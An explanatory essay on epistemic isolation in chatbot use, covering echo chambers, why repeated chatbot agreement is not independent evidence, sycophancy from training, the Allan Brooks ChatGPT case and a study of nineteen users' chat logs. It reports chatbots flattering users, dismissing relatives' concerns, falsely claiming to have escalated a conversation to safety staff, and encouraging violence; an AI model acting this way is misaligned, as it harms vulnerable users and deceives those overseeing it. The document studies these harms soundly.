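# Epistemic isolation in one-on-one use of AI assistants and companions

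## What epistemic isolation is and why outside checks matter

Epistemic isolation means that almost nothing tests a person's beliefs on some matter except the replies of a single conversation partner. That partner can be a spouse or a spiritual teacher, but for a growing number of people it is a chatbot. The chatbot may be an assistant, which is a general-purpose system such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, or a companion, such as Replika or a Character.AI persona, which people use mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates, ranging from 2% to 24%, of how common it is to use chatbots for companionship, emotional support or personal advice.

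The subject drew public attention through cases of heavy users developing delusions, which are fixed beliefs that persist despite conflicting evidence. The press calls this "AI psychosis". *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) avoids that label for the clinical phenomenon because it implies a cause that nobody has established, and the evidence so far consists of news stories, individual case reports and some early observational data. Epistemic isolation is a much more ordinary condition than delusion and may lead to nothing worse than a wrong answer.

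Something usually catches people's mistakes. A colleague doubts the idea, or it seems weaker the next morning. An outside check is any person, document, event or other system that could show a belief to be wrong and doesn't depend on the conversation that produced it. Epistemic isolation is a shortage of such checks on a particular question, so it differs from loneliness. A sociable man is isolated on a chest pain, or a suspicion about his wife, if he discusses it only with a chatbot. A woman who sees nobody for weeks may well be lonely, but she isn't isolated in this sense if she reads three newspapers and argues with their editorials. Isolation also differs from privacy, since someone who hides a diagnosis from her family but sees two doctors about it still has outside checks.

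Relying on an expert is harder to distinguish from isolation, because it can also mean taking one person's word. Everyone has to rely on experts, but a lot of checking supports that trust, as the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*. A driver who knows nothing about engines can see whether the car starts after a repair. Passengers can't follow aeronautical engineering, but planes rarely crash, which is a reason to respect the profession's licences and journals. Few outsiders can judge particle physics, but it supports nuclear engineering, and anyone can see whether a reactor works. Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) lists what a novice can look at when two experts disagree: their arguments, the number of other experts on each side, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records.

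So a patient who follows one doctor's advice is relying on much more than that doctor's word. Some of a chatbot's work has outside support too. Code that it writes either runs or crashes, and a user who has watched it fix spreadsheets for a year has real evidence of how well it does that. The problem arises when the user extends that trust to a subject with no such test. Nguyen admits that a good proof in number theory looks the same to a non-expert as mechanically generated garbage. A user who brings a homemade mathematical theory to a chatbot, as Allan Brooks did with ChatGPT, cannot tell just by looking at the theory whether it deserves the chatbot's praise.

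### Bubbles and echo chambers

Nguyen's *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* distinguishes two conditions that most writing on the subject treats as one. In an epistemic bubble, other views never reach the person. Someone whose social network consists entirely of clever, reliable professors of aesthetics will hear all about new opera but could miss her country's slide into fascism. Nobody lied to her, and a decent newspaper would fix the problem. In an echo chamber, other views reach the person, but she has already learned to distrust whoever holds them. Members of one online forum believed that a pizza restaurant was holding children captive. When one of them, Edgar Welch, went in with an assault rifle, found no children and gave himself up to the police, the other members concluded that he was a paid actor.

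A single chatbot creates at least a bubble, because any reply leaves things out and an agreeable one leaves out objections in particular. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), a study of how people and chatbots shift each other's opinions, describes models that soften disagreement or omit controversial counterpoints to avoid upsetting the user. It also cites work that found a similar effect when people search the web with a language model. It calls the danger "personalized echo chambers". Dohnány and colleagues write of a "single-person echo chamber", and Au Yeung and colleagues make the same comparison in their title. By Nguyen's definitions, these sources mostly describe bubbles, along with a side effect Nguyen also attributes to bubbles, in which a person who meets mainly agreement grows more confident than the evidence allows.

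It is less clear whether a chatbot can also create an echo chamber. Nguyen defines an echo chamber as a community whose members must share core beliefs, and one person using a chatbot is hardly a community. But a chatbot can discredit outside sources without a community. Suppose its replies suggest that the user's sister is jealous, or that specialists always reject new ideas at first. Nguyen describes how such warnings work using the philosopher Endre Begby's account of "evidential preemption". Because the user expected his sister to scoff, he discounts her scoffing. The prediction has also come true, which gives him some reason to trust the chatbot more. The effect is much the same if the user himself says his sister is jealous and the chatbot only politely agrees.

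Nguyen thinks somebody usually builds or maintains an echo chamber on purpose, because it gives them power. That fits a talk-radio host better than a chatbot. But Nguyen also describes a "personal" echo chamber that forms without malice, when a person with flawed judgement picks advisers who then confirm the flaw. Choosing human advisers this way takes time and some social effort. Dohnány and colleagues note that a user who dislikes a chatbot's manner can give it new instructions or open a fresh conversation.

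Epistemic bubbles and echo chambers need different remedies. Exposure to outside views breaks a bubble, so a link or a contrary article may be enough. In an echo chamber, the same article has no effect or hardens the belief. Nguyen's longest example of an escape is Derek Black, whom a neo-Nazi father had groomed to lead the movement. At college, a Jewish fellow student, Matthew Stevenson, kept inviting Black to Shabbat dinners and slowly earned Black's trust. After that, Black reconsidered everything else. This is only one case, and Nguyen leaves open how anyone could reliably produce such trust.

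### Why a check has to be independent

A person who is unsure of an answer often asks again. How much that helps depends on whether the second answer could have differed from the first. A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates the size of the effect.

Suppose a user believes he has made a mathematical discovery, and one claim of this kind is real for every 1,000 that are not. Suppose also that the chatbot endorses 90% of real discoveries and 60% of false ones. An endorsement is then 1.5 times as likely if the discovery is real (0.9 divided by 0.6). Under Bayes' rule, the user should multiply the prior odds of 1 to 1,000 by this likelihood ratio, which gives odds of 1.5 to 1,000, or a probability of about 0.15%.

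Now suppose he asks fifty times and gets fifty endorsements. If the answers are independent, meaning that, given whether the discovery is real, each is right or wrong regardless of the others, he can multiply the odds that it is real by 1.5 fifty times. That raises the odds by a factor of about 640 million and makes the discovery practically certain. But if whatever produced the first endorsement also produced the rest, the answers all share one error, and he can multiply by 1.5 only once.

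Suppose he also shows the work to a mathematician who judges it from scratch and endorses 90% of real discoveries but only 2% of false ones. Her endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 45.

| What the user has heard | Odds multiplied by | Odds that the discovery is real |
|---|---|---|
| One endorsement from the chatbot | 1.5 | 1.5 to 1,000 |
| Fifty independent endorsements | about 640 million | about 640,000 to 1 |
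| Fifty endorsements that share one error | 1.5 | 1.5 to 1,000 |
| The chatbot's endorsement and the mathematician's | 67.5 | 67.5 to 1,000 |
| The chatbot's endorsement and the mathematician's rejection | about 0.15 | about 0.15 to 1,000 |

Even with the mathematician's agreement, the user has only about a 6% chance of being right, because such discoveries are so rare. But her single opinion raised that chance far more than the forty-nine repetitions did.

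Goldman proves the general point. Let X and Y be two sources that both endorse a claim. The likelihood ratio for their joint endorsement splits into two factors:

P(X | true) / P(X | false) × P(Y | X, true) / P(Y | X, false)

The right-hand factor compares how often Y agrees with X when the claim is true with how often Y agrees when it is false. If those rates are equal, the factor is 1 and Y adds no evidence. This holds even if Y agrees with X only 40% of the time, as long as the rate is the same whether the claim is true or false. Nguyen illustrates the mistake of counting such agreement as evidence with an example from Wittgenstein, in which a man reads copy after copy of the same newspaper and grows surer of the headline each time.

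The invented numbers also suggest a test that a user could apply. If a chatbot endorses real discoveries 90% of the time and its answers are independent, it should reject a real discovery about five times in fifty. It would endorse one all fifty times only about once in 200 attempts, so perfect agreement is a sign that the answers are not independent.

In *When experts disagree*, David Coady argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that the formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. Nguyen partly agrees, arguing that although most scientists who accept climate change have never analysed the data and are trusting the specialists, their agreement still counts for something because they have good reasons for choosing whom to trust. That seems right about scientists, but it adds little weight to the user's fifty endorsements, because no new judge joined the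 conversation after the first.

A second source can know about the first and still be independent. Goldman allows for a critic who listens to someone's reasons, looks for objections that person never considered, and ends up agreeing. The critic still counts as independent because they might have caught an error. A second chatbot from another company, in a fresh conversation, is probably partly independent. It may share much of its training text and some of its habits with the first, but it has not spent three weeks agreeing with the user.

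### Sycophancy, context and memory

A chatbot's answers share an error partly because of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user at the expense of accuracy. Sycophancy comes largely from training. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of writing. Then people rate samples of its answers, and further training, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, shifts the model towards the kind of answer that scored well. Raters like to hear that they are right. Dohnány and colleagues describe the result as a proxy failure, because developers want answers that are accurate and good for people in the long run, but the training optimises ratings, which are only a stand-in for that. Au Yeung and colleagues cite research in which raters preferred answers that matched their own beliefs, whether or not the answers were accurate.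 They also report that on SycEval, a benchmark of mathematical and medical questions, models changed a correct answer to fit a user's mistaken one in about 15% of cases.

In the invented example, the 60% represents sycophancy. The chatbot recognises real discoveries as often as the mathematician, but its endorsement is worth much less because it also endorses so many false ones.

The rest of the dependence comes from context, which is the earlier messages and any stored memory of the user that a chatbot reads before it replies. The model processes the whole conversation again at every turn, so by the fiftieth question its input includes forty-nine earlier endorsements and the user's delighted response to each. Starting a new conversation removes this context only if nothing carries over, and many products do carry some of it over. Lucy Osler (2025), in *Hallucinating with AI*, quotes OpenAI's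 description of ChatGPT's memory: "New conversations build upon what it already knows about you". This is convenient for most purposes, but it is an easily overlooked defect for a user who wants a second opinion.

Dohnány and colleagues looked for this feedback in a simulation. One copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played a worker whose team had gone to lunch without them, with the assigned level of paranoia varying between conversations. Another copy played the chatbot, using one of six personas that ranged from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. Across 300 conversations of ten turns each, a third copy scored every message for paranoia from 1 to 10. Each side's score predicted the other side's next score, with a coefficient of 0.45 from user to chatbot and 0.37 from chatbot to user. This model's replies thus tended to be more paranoid when the preceding message was more paranoid. The simulation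 doesn't measure how people behave, because the users were software and some of the chatbots were instructed to reinforce the paranoia.

### Company that hides the drift

People who lose touch with how others see things usually get some warning, because their conversations go wrong or they have nobody to tell. In *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, Nielsen and Osler (2026) argue that a chatbot's company can hide these signs. They draw on the philosopher Edmund Husserl, who held that our sense of a common, objective world depends on other people, whose perspectives interlock with ours and sometimes correct them. In their account, a chatbot, unlike a friend, has no perspective of its own and no stake in how things are, yet it feels enough like someone that its agreement reassures users as a person's would. Over time, a user's sense of what is real and ordinary can shift, a process they call "existential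 drift". Some users would feel a tension between the world they share with the chatbot and the one outside. Others would notice nothing wrong because the chatbot keeps affirming and "understanding" them, so they would think they were still living in a shared world while they were leaving it. Unlike members of a cult, who have one another, such a user is alone in this world, which Nielsen and Osler suggest calling a "self-world".

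They rightly call the idea speculative. They add that most users hear from many sources besides a chatbot, so the lack of a real other may matter little for them, and that their concern is with people who already have weak ties to others. Au Yeung and colleagues describe something similar in the reported cases, where people withdrew from human contact while their engagement with the chatbot grew intense, which suggested sociability "redirected rather than diminished". But they acknowledge that this pattern partly reflects their own clinical framing, so it is weaker support than it seems. If the argument is right, loneliness is a poor measure of epistemic isolation. A companion that made a user less lonely, an effect that trials have tried to measure, could remove the discomfort that would have led the user to seek out other people, without adding any outside checks.

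Diaries isolate people too, of course, and so do books and long solitary work. A diarist can nurse a grievance for years without meeting a contrary word, and plenty of good work has come from people who shut the door. Osler takes up the comparison through Jaswant Singh Chail, who climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021 with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. In an earlier decade, Osler suggests, Chail might have planned this in a journal. He had instead spent weeks discussing it with a Replika companion called Sarai, whose replies told him that the plan was wise, that he was well trained and that it still loved him. A journal could have held the plan and the map of the castle. What it could not do was make the plan feel less like a private fantasy and more like a shared reality. (The psychiatric assessment after his arrest found psychosis, with auditory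 hallucinations. The case cannot show that the chatbot caused the delusions, and Osler's claim is that it sustained and embellished them.)

Osler gives a more everyday example of why an answer carries such force. She hears a ringing noise and asks her partner whether he hears it too, to find out whether it comes from outside or from her tinnitus. His yes is informative because he might have said no. But even a person's answer doesn't guarantee a check. Couples who reminisce together can talk each other into a false memory and hold it with more confidence than either would have alone.

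Still, the diarist has one advantage over the chatbot user, which is knowing that nobody has endorsed the discovery. The odds that the discovery is real stay at 1 to 1,000 after fifty diary entries and rise only to 1.5 to 1,000 after fifty agreeable replies, but those replies can easily feel like fifty opinions. A book's author has never met the reader and can't adjust the argument to please them, so even a book that suits the reader's views may include points they would rather not read.

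## Allan Brooks and ChatGPT: a false discovery and a second opinion

On May 6, 2025, Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Cobourg, Ontario, watched a video about pi with his eight-year-old son and later asked ChatGPT to explain it. Nine days later, he was warning the US National Security Agency that he could break modern encryption. Brooks was in his late forties, a separated father of three who had dropped out of high school. According to his lawyers, he had no history of mental illness. Over about 21 days, he spent some 300 hours in the conversation, writing around 90,000 words and receiving more than a million in reply.

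The case is unusually well documented because Brooks let other people read the transcript. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman analysed it for The New York Times, and Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, also analysed it. Milton's *Man vs. Machine* (2026) gives the fullest account. Brooks's lawyers reproduce several of ChatGPT's replies in the Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025). Those replies are good evidence of what Brooks read, but the lawyers' claims about what OpenAI knew and intended are allegations.

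### Asking ChatGPT whether it was real

The conversation began with a correct explanation of pi. Brooks then remarked that mathematics seemed like a 2D approach to a 4D world, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". By the 36th message after his first question, ChatGPT was comparing his ideas with those of the most advanced thinkers in physics. The remark grew into a theory in which numbers change over time. ChatGPT named it "chronoarithmics" and suggested trying it on the knapsack problem, a puzzle about packing the most value into a limited space.

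ChatGPT wrote Python code for this and guided Brooks through running it. Running code is normally a decent outside check, but Brooks had no training in computer science and did not know what the code did. ChatGPT both wrote the test and explained the results, so the hours his old laptop spent processing showed only that a program was running.

Brooks had doubts from the first day. He asked whether he sounded crazy or delusional, and ChatGPT answered "Not even remotely crazy". When he pointed out that he hadn't finished high school, it brought up Leonardo da Vinci. By May 13 ChatGPT was claiming that the theory could break encryption, and Brooks asked whether it was stuck in a role-play that existed only inside the conversation. That was almost exactly what was happening, but ChatGPT answered "No, I'm not roleplaying — and you're not hallucinating this". In the same message, it assured him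 that he had cracked 1024-bit keys and that his frustrating nights of debugging proved the work was real.

Brooks's lawyers count more than 50 such requests for a reality check and say that ChatGPT reassured him every time. For the reasons already given, fifty answers from one conversation are little better evidence than one. They may have done Brooks more harm than good, because ChatGPT treated his doubts as support for the theory. When he later worried about delusions of grandeur, ChatGPT listed among the reasons to dismiss the worry that he had "asked for peer review, verification, and expert opinion". It was treating his efforts to check the theory as evidence that he was sane.

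Another plaintiff, Michael Lines, describes the same failure. According to Ars Technica's *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus* (2026), he sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that ChatGPT pushed him into a religious mania. In his logs, ChatGPT persisted even after he said he feared he was delusional.

### Friends, a brother and silent experts

Early on, Brooks sent screenshots to four old friends, whose enthusiasm for the new mathematics encouraged him. They had taken no part in the conversation, so in one sense they were independent of it. But they were reading ChatGPT's own confident account of the theory, and nothing in Milton's narrative suggests that any of them could judge it.

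His older brother was a much better check, although he knew no more about number theory than the friends apparently did. When he visited, he was shocked by the state Brooks was in and told him to snap out of it. He based his judgment on what he could see, which was that Brooks was barely eating and sleeping badly. On May 19 Brooks told ChatGPT that his brother thought he was manic. ChatGPT replied sympathetically that the brother hadn't been there for the whole process, and that "not everyone is ready to glimpse what's under the veil". It also offered to help write a simpler version of the story for him.

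The reply gave Brooks a reason to discount his brother's view, much as happens in the echo chambers Nguyen describes. Brooks had started the concealment himself. He had told ChatGPT in the same exchange that he was now playing things down to his brother, and ChatGPT praised this as maturity. He was also sidestepping questions from colleagues who had noticed his work slipping. According to Milton, Brooks by this point trusted the chatbot more than he trusted his brother.

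Experts should have been able to settle the matter. On May 15, at ChatGPT's urging, Brooks wrote to the NSA, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and other institutions, attaching disclosure packages that ChatGPT had prepared. He also messaged cryptographers across North America on LinkedIn, where he had described himself as an independent researcher on ChatGPT's advice. Two days later he had one reply, from a cryptography expert who sent him puzzles to crack with the new theory and then stopped responding. The puzzles were the best test anyone offered him, because praise could not affect whether the theory solved them.

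Otherwise Brooks got no replies, which is weak evidence. Security agencies presumably ignore most letters from strangers who say they have broken all encryption, so he should have expected no reply if he was wrong. But he didn't know how agencies treat such letters, and ChatGPT gave him another explanation: "Real-time passive surveillance by at least one national security agency is now probable". According to the lawyers, it also told him that people weren't answering because the discoveries were so serious. Brooks started looking through his curtains for a black van.

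By the third week, ChatGPT claimed to have decoded a signal from deep space, and Brooks wrote to astronomers, including Jill Tarter, the former director of the SETI Institute, which searches for extraterrestrial intelligence. Nobody replied, and this silence eventually helped him. He could understand that Tarter was busy, but he had also written to dozens of junior researchers, and none of them was curious about a message from aliens. Surveillance and secrecy explained their silence much less well than they had explained the NSA's. He then went back to Google's chatbot, Gemini.

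### Two conversations with Gemini

The usual explanation is that Gemini ended Brooks's belief in his discovery because it hadn't been part of the conversation. Longreads quotes Hill and Freedman's article as saying that Gemini "came at it fresh", with the whole fantastical scenario in the first message instead of building up piece by piece. This is certainly part of the reason, since Gemini's input contained none of the three weeks of agreement that shaped each of ChatGPT's replies.

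Milton's account complicates the story, because Brooks had already asked Gemini about the theory while he was waiting for the agencies to answer. Gemini replied that if chronoarithmics were viable, he would be a modern-day Einstein. "This wouldn't just be genius," the reply continued. The praise was conditional, so strictly speaking Gemini hadn't endorsed the theory. But it was hardly a warning, and ChatGPT agreed with the reply wholeheartedly.

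Brooks had realised that his earlier prompts were leading, so on May 24 he opened a new chat with Gemini. He asked it to suppose that someone had created a mathematical framework that let ChatGPT solve complex knapsack problems with historic efficiency, and to estimate the odds that the framework was incorrect. Gemini replied that the chances of such a discovery being real were "extremely low (approaching 0%)", and that the AI was more likely mirroring its user's excitement. When Brooks asked about the benchmarks that ChatGPT claimed to have passed, Gemini answered that ChatGPT hadn't solved anything and was only producing text that sounded correct.

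ChatGPT defended the theory when Brooks confronted it. He passed messages between the two chatbots for half an hour, until ChatGPT conceded that the whole thing was fake.

The fresh start can't be the full explanation, because Gemini hadn't seen the ChatGPT conversation the first time either. By late May, the wording had changed, the claims were wilder and easier to reject, and Brooks was more willing to hear that they were wrong. Two attempts aren't enough to tell how much each of these changes mattered.

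Gemini's first answer on May 24 was also less of a check on the theory than it seemed. Brooks had described what the theory could do, and Gemini called it improbable without examining any mathematics. A real discoverer who sent the same description would presumably have received the same answer. But Brooks did learn how rarely such claims turn out to be true, and he got a mundane explanation for ChatGPT's enthusiasm. Both had been missing for 18 days. Gemini's later answers were more specific. They addressed whether ChatGPT had really run the computations it reported, which a programmer could investigate.

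### What Adler found in the transcript

Brooks then asked ChatGPT to report itself to OpenAI. It replied that it was escalating the conversation for review. When he demanded proof, it told him that it had submitted multiple critical flags and that OpenAI's safety teams would read the session manually. None of this was true. Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, was fairly sure that ChatGPT could not do this. But he told Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, that the messages were so emphatic that he began to wonder. He asked OpenAI, which confirmed that ChatGPT had no such ability. Adler needed an outside check on a chatbot's description of itself despite his years of inside knowledge, and it is hard to see how Brooks could have managed without one.

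These false reports could have prevented another check, since someone who believes that human reviewers already have his case may see no need to write to them. Brooks wrote to OpenAI anyway. According to extracts from Adler's analysis in the blog post *Chatbot Psychosis* (2025), he first received some automated messages, and then OpenAI's support team explained how to change the name that ChatGPT used for him. When he protested that he was reporting psychological harm, he received a generic message about hallucinations and the thumbs-down button. A support agent later acknowledged "a critical failure in the safeguards".

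ChatGPT's confession deserves no more trust than its earlier praise. Once Brooks was angry, the way to please him was to agree that he had been wronged, and ChatGPT did so lavishly, with files given names like "gaslighting log". Its false claims to have reported the matter to OpenAI probably came from the same tendency to please, because he badly wanted to hear that somebody was reading. His lawyers treat the confession as a sign that the product and OpenAI were aware of his condition. The confession shows that the conversation contained details of his distress, but not that anyone at OpenAI had seen them.

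Adler also ran a set of classifiers over the transcript. These are automated tools that label each message for some trait, and OpenAI had developed and published them with MIT. In one conversation of more than 200 ChatGPT messages, they gave these results:

| Trait | Share of ChatGPT's messages |
|---|---|
| Affirms the user's uniqueness | 90.9% |
| Unwavering agreement | 85.9% |
| Over-validation | 83.2% |
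| Constant positivity | 81.8% |

Adler notes that the rate varied between conversations, so the figures don't describe the whole three weeks. Still, they suggest that OpenAI could have noticed the pattern without waiting for a complaint. Such a classifier is a kind of second opinion that the user doesn't have to think to ask for. Adler thinks the signal existed but was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". Landymore adds in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that OpenAI hadn't said whether it used the classifiers on live conversations.

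Most of Adler's recommendations follow from these failures. He says companies should stop their chatbots from misdescribing what they can do, staff support teams properly, and use their own safety tools. He also wants people to be gently encouraged to end long sessions and start new ones, though this helps less if stored memory carries over.

### The lawsuit

Brooks sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 6, 2025. His was one of seven suits that the Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed in California that day. The lawyers allege that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o to market after too little testing and designed it to be addictive, deceptive and sycophantic. Tech Justice Law's *Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* lists the claims as defective design, failure to warn, negligence and violations of California's Unfair Competition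 Law. Brooks wants damages, warning labels, an independent monitor, and automatic alerts to a user's emergency contacts when suicidal or delusional thinking appears.

In late April 2025, roughly a week before Brooks asked about pi, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o noticeably more flattering. His lawyers say the withdrawal did not prevent what happened to him. If they are right, the problem wasn't confined to that update. The lawyers also point to the expanded memory that OpenAI had introduced that April.

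Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI called the situations in the seven suits "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings. OpenAI had already told Nolan that Brooks's conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. The company says it has reduced improper responses to such users by 65 to 80% after working with more than 170 mental health experts. It had not filed a statement of defence when Milton's article appeared in March 2026.

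In February 2026 a judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 suits and stayed them until a trial judge was in place, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The order, San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), includes Brooks's suit. In August Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' leadership team (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). The group had grown to 33 suits by December 1, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), and KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* describes litigation that is still under way. Brooks has left recruiting to work full time for a support group.

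### How much a second chatbot's opinion is worth

Asking Gemini may have helped Brooks only by luck, so his case doesn't show that other worried ChatGPT users should do the same. A lawsuit filed in March 2026 accuses Gemini of reinforcing another man's delusions. Researchers at City University of New York and King's College London tested several chatbots by posing as a user with signs of delusion. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* reports that Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model resisted them. With the versions tested, a user who switched from the newer ChatGPT model to Gemini would have moved to a chatbot more likely to encourage delusions.

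Other simulations also found differences between products. In one described by McGill University, London researchers tested eight language models on 16 scenarios of 12 turns each, half with explicit delusions and half with subtler ones. Some models protected the simulated user better than others. Clegg's *Shoggoths, Sycophancy, Psychosis, Oh My* discusses a simulation study in which every model failed to some extent to challenge delusional content, so a second chatbot can be better than the first and still share its weakness.

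*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of benchmark questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Chance alone would produce about a third on a question with four options. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Agreement between two good chatbots is therefore not independent confirmation, although benchmark questions are very different from a homemade theory of numbers, and the 60% figure can't simply be applied to a case like Brooks's.

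When a chatbot tends to flatter, its disagreement is more informative than its agreement. In the earlier invented example, the chatbot rejects 10% of real discoveries and 40% of false ones, so a rejection divides the odds that a discovery is real by four, while an endorsement multiplies them by only 1.5.

This holds only if yes is the answer that the user seems to want. On May 24 Brooks asked for the odds that the framework was *incorrect*, and a chatbot that leans towards its user's apparent view would lean towards rejecting it. He was right to drop the leading prompts, but the new one may have leaned a little the other way. A user can carry his slant from one chatbot to the next without noticing. A sensible precaution is to ask for the odds that the idea is right and, in a separate new conversation, the odds that it is wrong, presenting it as a stranger's both times. If the verdict changes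 with the wording, it contains little information about the idea.

People who get conflicting advice also have to decide which adviser to believe. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three randomised experiments in which people made decisions with an AI model's recommendation. When a second opinion always accompanied the recommendation, people followed the AI less often when it was wrong, but they also rejected it more often when it was right. It made no difference whether the second opinion came from a person or from another model. When people could choose when to ask a peer, they sometimes followed wrong recommendations less often without rejecting more of the right ones. These were short decision tasks, and unlike Brooks, the participants had not invested three weeks and their professional reputations in the answer.

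Brooks chose when to ask, and he was unusually persistent. A user with fewer doubts might never have opened Gemini, or might have stopped after the first reply mentioned genius. Second opinions can therefore help less if they depend on the user's initiative.

A competent human would have been a better judge than any of the chatbots, but Brooks wrote to dozens of people and got one answer. Experts have little time for unsolicited theories, and they are unlikely to have more now that chatbots help people write long, professional-looking disclosure packages. The one cryptographer who replied rightly saw that someone who thinks he can break encryption needs to test his theory on a message encrypted by somebody else, rather than get an opinion on it.

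## Nineteen users' chat logs: how false beliefs grow in conversation

Allan Brooks later helped a Stanford-led research team find other people with transcripts like his. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026) analysed the logs of 19 users who reported that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The team found some users through an online survey and others through journalists or the Human Line Project, a non-profit community for people who feel that AI has harmed them emotionally. Where the logs identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o, the model named in Brooks's lawsuit.

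About half the users came to believe in new pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half discussed at length whether the AI was sentient. Smaller groups performed rituals with the chatbot, thought they had supernatural powers or felt someone was watching them. Many of the conversations began harmlessly. One user wanted career advice and ended up planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another started by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of a fictional character. One of the 19 died by suicide.

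### Labelling the messages

There were too many messages to check by hand, so the team used a language model to label them. Researchers first read samples of the logs and wrote 28 codes, which are yes-or-no labels such as "the chatbot claims or implies that it has feelings". Each code had a definition and examples. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then read every message with the three before it and scored how well each code fitted, from 0 to 10. Most codes needed a score of at least 7 to count as a yes, and the codes about harm needed at least 9.

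To test Gemini's labels, the team took 20 messages for each code, half flagged by Gemini and half chosen at random. Three researchers judged each message without seeing Gemini's answer. The team measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when judges agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.613 among the researchers and 0.566 between Gemini and the researchers' majority view. That is tolerable for such subjective questions, but many labels could still be wrong.

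Gemini erred mostly by applying codes where the researchers did not. On the 280 random messages, it applied a code 49 times and the researchers 25 times. The true rates are therefore probably lower than the published ones, and for some codes possibly much lower. The table gives the main rates that Moore and colleagues report and how many of Gemini's labels the researchers upheld in the test. The rates are averages across users, which limits the influence of a single user who contributed almost a third of all the messages.

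| Code | Average rate | Labels upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot affirms or encourages the user | 65.0% of chatbot messages | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot gives the user or the topic grand significance | 37.5% of chatbot messages | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot restates what the user said | 36.3% of chatbot messages | 3 of 9 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% of chatbot messages | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot claims or implies sentience | 21.2% of chatbot messages | 13 of 14 |
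| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% of user messages | 8 of 12 |

More than 70% of the chatbots' messages received at least one code for sycophancy. That total includes restating what the user said, which good listeners also do. The team noticed a more worrying pattern in which the chatbot rephrased and extended a user's idea, then told the user that they were unique and that the idea had grand implications. But the researchers agreed with one another less on grand significance than on any other code in the table (kappa 0.167), and the figure for claims of sentience is much more reliable.

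Moore and colleagues also found signs of delusion in more than 45% of all messages, but this broad category includes mystical themes and treating the chatbot as a person. On the narrower measure in the table, chatbots endorsed delusions about twice as often as users did. Chatbots' messages also tend to be longer, which leaves more room for a false claim, so this difference doesn't establish that the chatbots were leading. Brooks, for example, received more than ten words for every one he wrote.

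### Affection, dismissed evidence and crises

All 19 users treated the chatbot as a person, and 15 expressed romantic interest in it. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience.

In one log, an outside check failed much as Brooks's brother did. The user was discussing AI sentience with the chatbot and brought in articles and accounts from people they knew as evidence against it. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others wanted to suppress. It is hard to know how common such dismissals were, because Gemini found them in 2.7% of chatbot messages, but the researchers confirmed none among the 20 messages they checked for that label.

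Only 1.6% of the users' messages expressed isolation, although 16 of the 19 users sent at least five such messages. This fits the earlier distinction between loneliness and epistemic isolation, since these people could test a belief almost entirely against a chatbot for weeks while rarely mentioning loneliness. This is weak evidence, though, because people don't necessarily write down what they feel.

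Two researchers checked every user message that Gemini had flagged as suicidal or violent, and confirmed 69 as suicidal and 82 as violent. Only Gemini labelled the chatbots' replies, which were inconsistent. Within three messages of a suicidal message, the chatbot acknowledged the user's pain in 66.2% of cases, discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. After violent messages, it discouraged violence in only 16.7% of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in 33.3%.

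The last figure is the study's most alarming and one of its least reliable. In the test, the researchers upheld only three of the ten labels for facilitating violence, and just two users sent five or more violent messages. Still, the team quotes one clear example. A user who believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend threatened to kill people there. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and, if he still wanted revenge, take it with her beside him.

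### A delusion shared by two

These rates describe what the conversations contained, but they don't measure how much the chatbots contributed to the users' beliefs. The users might have come to believe the same things anyway, with the chatbots only repeating their ideas back. People have long built new technology into their delusions. A 1919 psychoanalytic paper described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them, and later patients had delusions about radio and television.

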